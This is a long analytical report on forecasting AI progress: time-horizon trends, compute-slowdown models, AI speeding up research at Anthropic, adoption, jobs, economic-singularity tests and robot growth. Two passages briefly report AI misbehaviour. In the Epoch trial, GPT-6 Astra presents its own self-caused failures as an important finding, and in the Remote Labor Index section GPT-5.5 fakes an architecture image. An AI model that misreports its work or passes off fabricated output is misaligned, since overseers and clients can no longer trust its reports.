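On this rough reconstruction, the 50% horizon doubled about every five months, not much slower than on METR's tests, while the 80% horizon barely changed. The agents got better at long tasks without becoming much more dependable on short ones. The 80% figures are less reliable because they are extrapolated to tasks much shorter than those in either group. OpenAI also warns that its researchers may have changed the mix of tasks they give to agents. If they gave them harder tasks as the models improved, the figures would understate the progress.

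If the 33-fold gap is a fixed "messiness tax", it delays a forecast by about five doublings, or 20 months at one doubling every four months. Naam makes the more serious claim that the gap is widening, which would also flatten the trend.

### From computing power to time horizons

None of these measurements shows how much of the progress came from computing power. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, offer a simple theory. It begins with two equations:

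Y = F(A × C)

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

Y is the time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the quality of the algorithms, so A × C is effective compute. E is the computing power that researchers use for experiments. In the second equation, algorithms improve faster with more experiments, and β measures how much harder new ideas become to find as algorithms get better.

Taking logarithms of the first equation and differentiating gives

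growth of Y = ε × (growth of C + growth of A)

where ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when effective compute rises by 1%.

Dividing the second equation by A shows that algorithms improve at a rate proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. This rate can stay constant only if A^β grows as fast as E^λ. In the long run, therefore,

growth of A = (λ/β) × growth of E

Whitfill and colleagues assume that developers increase training and experiments in the same proportion. The growth of C and of E then equals the growth of total research compute, and the equations combine into

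growth of Y = ε × (1 + λ/β) × growth of research compute

From 2019 to 2025, both horizons and computing power grew at roughly constant rates. In this model, that is possible only if ε is constant, so the horizon follows a power law in effective compute. If the power law continues to hold, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves the growth rate of the horizon.

Under the paper's estimates of ε = 0.454 and λ/β = 0.95, ten times the training compute makes the horizon 2.8 times as long if the algorithms stay the same. If developers also have ten times the computing power for experiments, better algorithms eventually multiply it by another 2.7. Together, the two effects make the horizon 7.7 times as long. In logarithmic terms, then, nearly half of the growth that people credit to better algorithms or more computing power comes through experiments.

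### A test on two model families

According to the theory, plotting the logarithm of the time horizon against the logarithm of training compute should give a straight line for models with the same algorithms. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, model families whose members differ mainly in size. They measured Llama's horizons on METR's tasks, less carefully than METR usually does, and also inferred horizons from other benchmarks.

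A single slope fitted to 30 data points, with a separate starting level for each combination of model family and benchmark, explained 91% of the variation not explained by those levels. Some of the larger models fell below the line, perhaps because Meta had trained all sizes of Llama on the same data instead of giving larger models more. Adjusting for this raised the figure to 95%.

The fit is good over about four orders of magnitude of training compute, but it comes from only two model families. It supports the power law but does not test the claim about experiments, because algorithms do not change within a family. Whitfill and colleagues call the evidence limited and note that other theories would also predict a straight line.

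### How much a slowdown would delay longer tasks

Whitfill and colleagues used OpenAI's 2025 projection of its computing spending for their forecast. The projected growth stays close to the old trend until about 2028 and then slows, as expected given limits on chips and money. They assumed that growth after 2030 would continue at the 2029 to 2030 rate.

Under this plan, models reach one-month tasks at 50% success in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, they reach them seven years later than under the simple trend. This delay is longer because the 80% horizon lags behind the 50% horizon, so more of its growth takes place after the slowdown. For example, if the growth rate halves at the start of 2028, a horizon due in January 2029 under the old trend arrives one year late, and one due in January 2033 arrives five years late.

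These dates rest on several assumptions:

- the power law holds for horizons much longer than anyone has measured;
- developers keep dividing their computing power between training and experiments in the same way;
- a shortage of computing power, not of researchers, limits the improvement of algorithms;
- AI systems do not relieve that limit by doing the research themselves.

The paper relaxes some of these assumptions. Adding human researchers makes little difference, because halving the growth of computing power then reduces horizon growth by 45% instead of 50%. Allowing ε to fall as models get larger matters much more, since it delays a one-week horizon by seven years instead of two. That version fits the two families slightly better, but it already looks too pessimistic, because METR's lower bound of 16 hours in early 2026 is only 1.3 doublings short of a 40-hour week.

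Recent data also weaken the central claim. If the doubling time falls from seven months to four, the logarithm of the horizon grows 75% faster. For strict proportionality to explain this, growth in training compute would have had to rise from fivefold to about 17-fold a year. Epoch AI's data show no such jump. OpenAI's total research compute may have followed a different path from the largest training runs, but it is more likely that developers got more out of each operation, for instance through reinforcement learning. Slower growth in computing power could still slow progress a great deal, but the dates of 2033 and later depend on a conversion rate between compute and horizon that seems to have changed since the paper appeared.

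### How research feedback changes the result

The most important objection concerns research feedback, which Whitfill and colleagues exclude on purpose. If AI systems can do the work of researchers, better algorithms increase the supply of research labour, which improves the algorithms further. The variant of their model with human researchers shows how much this could matter:

growth of A = (λ/β) × [(1 − α) × growth of E + α × growth of L]

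L is research labour and α is its weight relative to experiments. For OpenAI, the paper uses an estimate of 0.67.

Now suppose AI systems do all the research. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on its chips and on how efficiently its algorithms use them, so L grows as fast as computing power and A together. Substituting this into the equation gives

growth of A = (λ/β) ÷ (1 − α × λ/β) × growth of computing power

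With the estimates above, algorithms improve 2.6% for each 1% increase in computing power, up from 0.95% without feedback. Horizons then grow about 1.9 times as fast as without feedback. If the growth of computing power halved, horizons would still grow at 93% of the old pace, so fully automated research could cancel nearly all of the delay in the paper's forecast.

If the product α × λ/β reached 1, better algorithms would produce enough extra research to keep growth accelerating on a fixed stock of chips, which is the "software-only singularity" that Whitfill and colleagues rule out. Here the product is 0.64, so feedback speeds up progress, but progress still depends on more chips. With α at 0.67, λ/β would need to be about 1.5 instead of 0.95 for the product to reach 1, and nobody has measured λ/β precisely enough to be confident that it is lower than that.

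The equation may also overstate what extra labour can do, because in it a company can make up for any shortage of experiments by adding researchers, however severe the shortage. If testing each good idea takes a large training run, even a million AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

### Faster-than-exponential forecasts

The forecasts behind *AI 2027* include research feedback and a separate assumption about how the 80% time horizon grows. Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic each gave about 40% probability to ordinary exponential growth and about 40% to growth in which each doubling takes less time than the last. They were forecasting when a "superhuman coder" would arrive, meaning a system that can do AI researchers' coding much faster and more cheaply than people.

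The argument for such a curve is that once tasks are long, making them longer may require few new skills. A person who can manage a one-year project can usually manage a two-year one, whereas moving from one-minute to one-hour tasks requires planning and the ability to recover from mistakes. If AI ever matches people on tasks of every length, its horizon will be infinite, which an ordinary exponential never reaches.

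The predicted date depends heavily on whether every doubling takes the same time or each is faster than the last. Lifland set the threshold for a superhuman coder at ten years of work, and Jurkovic set it at a month and a half. Both started from 15 minutes, which puts Lifland's threshold 16.3 doublings away and Jurkovic's 10. If every doubling takes four months, Lifland's threshold arrives after 65 months and Jurkovic's after 40. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they arrive after 33 and 26 months. The 80-fold difference between the thresholds therefore shifts the date by 25 months in the first case and seven in the second.

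The computational physicist who writes as titotal examined the model in 2025 and objected that the data did not justify this curve. Infinitely many curves grow faster than exponentially, and two of them can fit METR's measurements about equally well even though one gives an infinite horizon by 2030 and the other a horizon of a few months. The model also treated the starting value of 15 minutes as exact, despite the wide error bars on METR's chart. Even in the runs labelled exponential, an adjustment for AI's help with research made growth faster than exponential. The simulations' results therefore mostly followed from what the forecasters already believed.

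Lifland checked the critique for errors, accepted some of its points and revised the model, but he still disagreed about method. His side can reasonably reply to the complaint about fit that choosing a plain exponential is also a judgement. METR found that an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbolic curve like von Foerster's, but a curve that bends upwards only at longer horizons would have looked much the same as an exponential over that period.

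The AI Futures Project's new model, published in December 2025, has the same issue. One of its parameters sets how much easier or harder each doubling of the horizon becomes. A reader reported that changing only this parameter, to the value that makes the horizon grow exponentially with effective compute, delayed the "automated coder" to 2042. The reader considered this value closer to the recent trend. The rerun shows that much of the case for an earlier date depends on a quantity that nobody has measured directly, though it does not show that 2042 is the right date.

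Later measurements have not settled the matter. When GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, a reader of tdo's post pointed out that *AI 2027*'s faster curve required four hours by the end of that year. By Naam's account, Mythos Preview reached four hours in early 2026. The curve's date was slightly too early, but much closer than it had seemed when GPT-5 came out.

### Evidence of feedback in 2026

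It is easier to investigate whether AI is already speeding up AI research. Engineers at Anthropic merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though the company says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. By Claude's own rating, it led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February.

Staff estimates are higher still. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that in informal polls in October, Anthropic employees who used its most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considered these polls very weak evidence. Earlier in the year, in a review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had criticised a staff survey for its small sample and its framing, and noted that people find such questions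 hard to answer accurately. Even if the 12-fold estimate were accurate, the company would not necessarily progress 12 times as fast, because a researcher who writes code faster may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

The best evidence so far comes from an investigation by METR staff inside Anthropic between August and October 2026. They examined internal benchmark scores and data on computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. Using Anthropic's version of the capabilities index, they found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. It tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). If so, the use of AI alone would have made scores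 rise about 1.7 times as fast as before.

The blogger thezvi points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that six weeks earlier, the published estimate for Anthropic was a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. Anthropic then reported a speed-up of 1.7 times with its Haiku 5.5 model. METR's figure is higher because it includes models that Anthropic had not released. Without those models, a reader could still argue that progress had jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

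There are good reasons not to treat 1.9 as a settled number:

- The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models, according to Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*.
- Anthropic's progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. Naam thinks that much of the publicly visible acceleration came from catching up with competitors.
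- Naam also cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.
- The index measures tasks that are easy to check, so it may exaggerate progress on research as a whole.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot resolve these points. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the removal by saying the details could show other developers how to go faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He agreed that AI was speeding up the company's research but said it was hard to tell by how much.

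Some feedback therefore seems likely, though its size is uncertain. Its effect on predicted dates depends on whether it keeps growing. At one doubling every four months, going from a 16-hour horizon to one of a working year takes 28 months. If the pace doubles once and then holds steady, it takes 14 months. If each improvement in AI speeds up research further, it takes less than 14. One year of faster progress is too little data to tell these last two cases apart. METR saw no clear obstacle to further acceleration over the next 12 months, although its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation.

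People still do the parts of research that are hardest to check. METR heard that AI mainly assists Anthropic's researchers instead of working independently. OpenAI researchers said the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra still came mostly from people, although one researcher who works on the first stage of training credited an agent with important ideas. By contrast, the 2.6% figure above is based on the assumption that AI has taken over all research labour, including choosing what to study.

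### Does a slowdown around 2030 set a deadline?

Benjamin Todd, who founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, argues that the inputs to AI progress, such as computing power and research staff, cannot keep growing at their present rate much beyond 2030. He thinks that if AI has not made a decisive breakthrough by about then, such as automating AI research, one will become less likely each year.

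A simple calculation can test this. Suppose a breakthrough requires effective compute to increase after 2026 by anywhere from zero to ten orders of magnitude, with every value equally likely. Suppose also that effective compute grows tenfold a year until the end of 2030 and 2.5-fold a year after that.

| Year | Chance of a breakthrough that year, if none has happened yet |
|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% |
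| 2030 | 14% |
| 2031 | 7% |
| 2035 | 9% |

The yearly chance of a breakthrough halves when growth slows, as Todd's argument suggests. It then rises slowly, because each year without a breakthrough rules out some of the remaining possible requirements. The chance keeps falling only if growth keeps slowing or the forecaster thought smaller requirements more likely from the start.

The slowdown also doesn't make a breakthrough by 2030 probable. The chance is 40% in this example, but it would be 80% if the requirement lay somewhere between zero and five orders of magnitude. The difference comes entirely from the assumed requirement, which can't be inferred from a limit on chips or electricity.

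The slowdown could also come later than 2030, because rising revenue pays for more computing power. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* reports that the leading companies' revenue grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annualised rate of eightfold in early 2026. Anthropic's slower growth in the third quarter of 2026 makes a later slowdown less certain.

Todd's conclusion also depends on what AI still lacks. If AI needs a new idea more than it needs larger models, as LeCun believes, the chance of finding that idea in a given year may depend on how many researchers there are and how many experiments they can run. Both numbers would be higher in 2031 than in 2027, even if their growth had slowed, so the yearly chance need not fall.

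If AI systems were doing most AI research by 2030, better algorithms could make up for much of the shortfall in chip growth. A forecaster who expects progress to fade after 2030 therefore has to assume that AI research will still depend heavily on humans by then.

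## Use of AI and its effect on jobs and output

Better models change the economy only when people use them. Forecasters often call this use "deployment", but the word covers three quantities: how many people or firms use AI, how much they use it, and how much work it completes unaided. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a recipe once a week counts as one user, and so does a programmer who keeps ten agents running all day.

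### How many people and firms use AI

ChatGPT has one of the longest public records. These are some of OpenAI's figures, as collected in IT之家's *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026):

| Date | Weekly users |
|---|---|
| November 2023 | 100 million |
| October 2024 | 250 million |
| October 2025 | 800 million |
| February 2026 | Over 900 million |
| End of August 2026 | Over 1 billion |
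| September to October 2026 | 1.2 billion |

ChatGPT's user numbers more than tripled in the year to October 2025 and grew by about 50% in the following year. Growth was also uneven within the second year. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports that ChatGPT approached a billion weekly users seven months later than OpenAI had projected, after a backlash against GPT-5 and stronger competition. It then added 200 million users in two months, according to an interview with OpenAI's head of consumer products reported in 新浪网's *OpenAI ChatGPT最新数据* (2026).

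ChatGPT's user base can double only 2.3 more times before it equals the number of people online, which was about 6 billion in 2025 according to the International Telecommunication Union. It would reach that limit in late 2030 at 50% growth a year, or in spring 2028 at the pace of September and October 2026. The real limit is lower, because OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China and some people prefer a rival. Google's Gemini also has a billion users, but TVN24's *Globalny fenomen. Ponad miliard każdego tygodnia* points out that Google counts them monthly, which includes more occasional users.

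In its regular business survey, the US Census Bureau used to ask firms whether they used AI "in producing goods or services". The share answering yes rose from 3.7% in September 2023 to about 10% in autumn 2025. The Bureau then changed the question to cover any business function, such as marketing or bookkeeping, and the share jumped to around 18%. Joining the two series would make adoption appear to nearly double within weeks, although firms had probably changed very little. On the new question, the share rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to figures that the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis and the economist Alex Tabarrok reported in August 2026. If that pace of six percentage points a year continued, half of US firms would be using AI in 2031. The survey counts a firm that uses AI for the occasional email the same as one that runs its customer service on it.

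### How much they use it

The amount of AI each person uses has no such ceiling, since one person can run many agents at once. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people use ChatGPT more often and for more kinds of tasks the longer they have had it. Users have also become more willing to pay. OpenAI had about 15.5 million paying customers at the end of 2024, by media estimates, and over 100 million two years later. Their share of weekly users rose from about 5% to 8%, though the later figure includes business accounts and the earlier one may not.

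The fastest recorded growth in AI use is among OpenAI's own researchers. At the start of 2026, the median researcher used coding agents only modestly. By mid-August, OpenAI (2026) reports, the median researcher was using more than $600 worth a day at the prices OpenAI charges outside developers, and the heaviest tenth of users were using more than $7,000 worth. The agents together ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human worked. Before June, their total running time was less than the humans' total working time.

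According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, this spending has recently doubled roughly every month. If that continued for a year, the median researcher would be using about $2.5 million of AI a day, and a thousand such researchers would use the equivalent of OpenAI's third-quarter revenue in four days. OpenAI pays less than its list prices for its own computing, but this growth still has to slow soon. Spending that doubles every month grows about 4,000-fold in a year, while the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year. A small group's AI use can grow that fast for a few months if it starts from almost nothing, but use across the whole economy cannot.

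Spending is also a poor measure of output. Willison (2026), a software developer, read the figures off OpenAI's chart and found that spending was flat at about $150 a day in early July, then quadrupled by late August. His best guess was that staff had gained access to the model later released as GPT-6 Astra. If so, part of the increase may reflect a more expensive model rather than more work. An agent may also run for eight hours and produce something the researcher throws away.

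### How much work AI completes unaided

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), the best-known test of AI working unaided, uses freelance projects that clients had already paid a human to do, in fields such as architecture, animation, audio and data analysis. The 240 projects are worth more than $140,000 in total and took people 29 hours each on average, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026). The AI system receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the freelancer's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which they judge the AI's work at least as good.

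| Date | Best system | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

When the first results appeared, Jones (2025) wrote in *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds* that they suggested AI could not replace people at work "if it tried". A year later, the best rate was more than 16 times as high.

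Some of that increase comes from better testing. Epoch AI's *what do economic value benchmarks tell us* argues that the first round probably did not show everything the models could do. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* says that in the July round each model had a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project, and a second agent that criticised its work as a demanding client would. Fable 5 also had a budget of $150 per project. The median project had cost the client $200, so on many jobs the saving would have been small.

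The Center for AI Safety describes the rate as doubling every three months, which fits the figures. That pace can't last, because it would take the rate past 100% by about March 2027. A logistic curve with a ceiling of 100%, drawn through the first and latest results, passes 90% around August 2027. If the November runner-up, Claude Opus 5.5 at 21.3%, is used as the latest point, the curve passes 90% in spring 2028. I would treat both dates as rough, because some projects may stay out of reach for longer than either curve implies.

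Even a score of 90% would not mean that AI could do 90% of remote work, because the test leaves out conversations with clients and assignments that last for months. Epoch AI expects high scores on such tests to mean that professionals delegate more of the execution to AI, much as programmers already do, and not that whole jobs disappear.

The results also cast doubt on time horizons as a guide to jobs. Time horizons are based on the assumption that tasks which take people longer are harder for AI, but on these projects the models' success rate did not fall as human working time rose. The models could not transcribe a piece of music, which a professional can do quickly, yet they finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Forecasts that AI will take over month-long projects once its time horizon reaches a month therefore rely on a pattern in software work that does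 not hold across remote work in general.

Checking the work is also hard to automate. The Center built an AI judge and tuned it on older models until it matched the human evaluators. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while the humans passed 6.3%. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had faked a picture of a bathroom with an image generator, and someone had to open the 3D model to notice. Firms that hand work to AI will face the same problem, and the cost of checking will reduce their savings.

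### Epoch's attempt to automate itself

Epoch AI ran a similar trial on its staff's work, such as designing graphics and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded six models in October against the standards Epoch sets for employees. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of the runs could not return an answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing.

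Newer models did not change this result. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of six models met the employee standard. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* dates that trial to 17 November, a week after Fable 5.2 had topped the Remote Labor Index. The two results are compatible because the index's freelance briefs contain most of what a worker needs to know, while an Epoch employee has to learn the house style and decide which results matter.

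A model that scores 65% may still automate far less than two-thirds of the work. Suppose a piece of work is usable only if it meets ten requirements, and a model meets each one independently with the same probability. About 1% of its work is usable if that probability is 65%, and about 60% if it is 95%. Steady improvement can therefore have almost no economic effect for years and then a large one within a short time. Epoch has seen this on a small scale. It dropped basic chart-making from the trial because Fable 5.1 usually got it right on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

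### Half of entry-level office jobs

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, told Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The prediction runs until May 2030, but he said "could" and did not define an entry-level job, so people may still disagree then about whether it came true.

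US unemployment was 4.2% when he spoke and 4.4% at the end of 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Reaching 10% would take nearly 10 million more unemployed people. But total unemployment is an imprecise measure of what happens to junior office workers, because they make up a small part of the workforce. Some who can't find an office job also study for longer or take other work.

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from ADP, the largest US payroll company. They found that since late 2022, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the jobs most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed jobs. Older workers in the same jobs had seen no such fall. In an update of August 2026 they put the gap at 19% but still found no widespread displacement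 of workers.

The gap could have causes other than AI. US interest rates rose steeply in 2022, just as technology companies were concluding that they had hired too many people during the pandemic. The Stanford team compared jobs within the same firm, so a shock that affects all of a firm's jobs equally should cancel out. The gap also remained when they left out technology firms. These checks weaken the objection but don't rule it out, because a firm under pressure may stop hiring junior programmers before receptionists.

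Another possible cause is a tax rule that from 2022 made US companies deduct the cost of developing software over several years. Congress reversed the rule for domestic work in July 2025. If the rule had been the main cause, the gap should have begun to narrow after that, but it widened.

The timing is the strongest reason to doubt that AI caused the gap. The gap began to open soon after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and almost a year later fewer than 4% of US firms reported using AI to produce anything. *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, linked a survey of 25,000 Danish workers to official records and ruled out average effects of AI on pay or hours of more than about 1%. Its data end in 2024, before coding agents became widespread, so they are better evidence about the start of the gap than about its recent growth.

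Interviews by Anthropic's economists suggest that AI could hurt young people by slowing hiring, without causing layoffs. Qubit's *Nem rúgnak ki, csak nem vesznek fel* (2026) reports that only two of 58 US client firms of Anthropic had abolished a role and dismissed someone because of automation, but two-thirds were hiring fewer people than they would have without AI. Nine had cut contractors. Ten had hired people because of AI, mostly to introduce and support it. The firms are not a random sample, and customers of an AI company probably use AI more than most. Their accounts still match the Stanford pattern, since a hiring slowdown mainly affects people who do not yet have a job.

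If the Stanford gap keeps widening by six percentage points a year, it will reach 50% in autumn 2031, after Amodei's deadline. If it keeps growing by the same factor each year, it will reach 50% in early 2029. Two estimates are too few to tell which pattern is right. The gap covers only the most exposed jobs, so even a 50% gap would be less than Amodei predicted for entry-level office work as a whole.

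Cheaper work can also create demand. OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a study with the freelance marketplace Upwork, finds that demand is shifting between kinds of freelance work and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and more hours. Both companies benefit from that conclusion, and total demand for freelancers could have fallen even if AI-related projects are larger.

### AI as a normal technology

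Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, give the fullest argument that effects will come slowly. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) they accept that AI may transform the economy as electricity did, but expect this to take decades. Like Sarma and colleagues, they distinguish inventing a technology from building products and putting them to use. Faster invention does little to speed up adoption, because other things hold adoption back:

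- **Organisations.** A factory that replaced its steam engine with an electric motor gained little until its owners rearranged the building and retrained the staff. Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to need similar changes to benefit from AI.
- **Safety.** Where mistakes are costly, regulators and managers want evidence before they trust a system. A widely used program for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases.
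- **Learning.** Some knowledge comes only from use. Developers of self-driving cars had to drive millions of miles on a small scale before they could safely expand, and more computing power could not replace all of that experience.

A large number of users doesn't necessarily mean that AI is used for a large share of work. In a 2024 survey, about 40% of US adults reported using generative AI, but that use accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

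The usual reply is that software agents avoid much of this delay. An agent runs on computers that firms already own, and its developer can replace it with a better one overnight. PYMNTS reports that ChatGPT's app reached a billion monthly users in three years, while Google Maps, TikTok, Instagram and YouTube each took five to eight. Adoption in mathematics is more telling because it concerns professional work. Epoch AI found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, and 6% credited AI with a substantial contribution to the research. Mathematicians may have become more willing to disclose their use of AI, but that is unlikely to explain a sixfold rise in four months.

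Unlike most firms, mathematicians need no regulator's permission and can often check a proof themselves. The Anthropic interviews describe the kinds of obstacle that Narayanan and Kapoor expect firms to face. Automation ordered by management often stalled because it depended on experts who did not want to build their own replacement. Much of the AI software that firms bought was out of date within months. One manager complained that employees used the ten hours a week they had saved to walk their dogs. The firms that gained most had reorganised work around AI, for instance by making programmers also responsible for product design and talks with customers.

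Both sides can therefore be right about different parts of the economy. I find Narayanan and Kapoor persuasive about hospitals, courts and large firms, but much less persuasive about work that one person can give to an AI agent and check alone.

### More code, few more releases

The optimists' case should be strongest in programming, since agents are good at it and programmers adopted them early. The economists Mert Demirer, Leon Musolff and Liyuan Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, according to MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026). Downloads did not rise correspondingly.

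A simple model shows how a large gain can shrink in this way. Suppose coding takes up a share s of the work behind a release, and AI makes coding 2.8 times as fast without affecting the rest. The output of releases then rises by a factor of

1 ÷ (1 − s + s/2.8)

This equals 1.3 when s is about 36%. The other 64% would be work such as deciding what to build, testing and review. Even if coding became instantaneous, releases would rise by only 56%. The Jones and Tonetti model applies the same logic to the economy, which the slowest parts of production hold back for decades. This logic stops applying once AI can do the other 64% too, and Epoch's trials suggest that models are still weakest at this kind of judgement.

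The estimate is limited because some of the extra code may go into improving existing products, which a count of releases misses. The missing downloads are harder to explain away, though people have limited time for new software, however good it is.

### Nordhaus's tests for an economic singularity

If AI were about to transform the whole economy, some signs should appear in national statistics beforehand. William Nordhaus worked out what those signs would be in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (2021). He defines a singularity as a point after which improvements in computing make economic growth accelerate sharply.

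Much depends on how easily computers can replace other inputs such as labour. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution, σ. In a standard model with two inputs, computing capital K and labour L, their shares of income are related by

(share of K) ÷ (share of L) = constant × (K/L)^((σ − 1)/σ)

If σ is above 1, the share of computing capital rises as computers become more plentiful, until output depends almost entirely on computing capital, which firms can increase quickly. If σ is below 1, that share falls and scarce labour limits growth, however many computers there are.

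As an invented example, suppose computing capital earns 5% of income and computing power per worker grows 2.5-fold a year, about the recent growth rate of quarterly additions to AI computing capacity. With σ at 1.25, computing capital earns half of all income after about 16 years. With σ at 1.05, this takes about 67 years, so a forecaster who knew the growth of computing power exactly could still be wrong by about 50 years by misjudging σ. With σ below 1, computing capital never earns half of all income.

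Nordhaus therefore looked for signs of a high σ in US data. As a singularity approached, productivity and wages should grow increasingly fast, capital's share of income should rise, and so should the share of capital made up of computers and software. He also tested whether consumers spend a growing part of their budgets on the goods whose prices fall fastest. If they do not, rapid progress in computing affects a shrinking part of the economy, as happened with farming.

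Most of the tests came out negative, including the one for productivity growth. The two exceptions were capital's share of income and information technology's share of capital. Both were rising, but so slowly that on their existing trends they would take about a century or more to reach the levels he associated with a singularity.

His data predate ChatGPT. Newer figures for the two positive tests point in the same direction. Investment in computing infrastructure has doubled as a share of US GDP, and labour's share of income in US business fell to 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since records began in 1947. But labour's share has been falling since about 2000, so AI can't be the main cause. Heavy investment also reflects what companies expect from AI more than what it has produced.

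A deeper objection is that σ could rise well above its historical value if AI learns to do most of what workers do. Past data would give little warning of this, because they show how well earlier computers could replace workers, and those computers could not take on a freelance project from a written brief. Nordhaus's results are good evidence that no singularity was near with the computers of the 2010s. For AI, the productivity test is the most useful one, because investment alone is not enough to meet it.

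## Growth in robots

AI agents can do office work on computers that firms already own. Construction, care, farming and most manufacturing also need machines that can move things, and manufacturers have to build each one. Predictions that AI will soon transform the physical economy therefore depend on how fast they can produce robots and how soon those robots become useful.

### Factory robots, humanoids and driverless taxis

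The International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry association, has compiled robot statistics for three decades. Most industrial robots are jointed arms that weld, lift or assemble at a fixed place on a production line. According to IFR's *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026), factories installed more than 600,000 industrial robots in 2025, 11% more than in 2024, and had 5 million in use.

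Long-run growth in robot installations is roughly exponential, but slow and uneven. According to figures in IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025), yearly installations more than doubled in the decade to 2024 but stayed between 500,000 and about 555,000 from 2021 to 2024. China accounted for essentially all the growth in 2025. Its factories installed 354,000 robots, up 20%, while the rest of the world's total stayed at about 247,000.

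Humanoid robots have a much shorter record, and market researchers disagree about what to count. The IFR counts robots that look human-like and can work autonomously in places designed for people, even if they have no legs. It counted about 7,000 sales in 2025, leaving out consumer and military robots, according to The Straits Times' *Humanoid robots draw billions in investment, but just 7,000 sales worldwide* (2026). The research firm Omdia counted about 13,000, TechNode (2026) reports. Counterpoint Research counted 16,000 installations in *Global Humanoid Robot Installations Reach 16,000 Units in 2025*, and IDC counted about 18,000 shipments, according to Jiemian's *IDC sees global humanoid robot shipments at about 18,000 units in 2025*.

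All the counts that cover 2026 show rapid growth. Counterpoint Research (2026) found that manufacturers shipped over 22,000 humanoids in the first half of 2026, nearly four times as many as a year earlier. They shipped another 16,000 in the third quarter, according to IT之家's *Counterpoint：今年 Q3 全球人形机器人出货突破 1.6 万台，服务场景成核心增长驱动力* (2026).

Driverless taxis have grown about as fast, though less steadily. Alphabet's Waymo went from 50,000 paid rides a week in May 2024 to 500,000 in March 2026, according to Liberal.gr's *Waymo* (2026). About two-thirds of those rides were in California, where the regulator publishes detailed figures. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports about 357,000 rides a week there in September 2026, up 50% in a year. Total rides in the third quarter were 3% lower than in the second, partly because Waymo had stopped using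 freeways for more than two months.

| Trend | Latest figure | Recent growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Industrial robots in use | 5 million (2025) | 9% a year | 8 years |
| Humanoids shipped | 22,000 (first half of 2026) | Nearly fourfold in a year | 6 months |
| Waymo rides in the US | 500,000 a week (March 2026) | Tenfold in 22 months | 7 months |
| Waymo rides in California | 357,000 a week (September 2026) | 50% in a year | 20 months |

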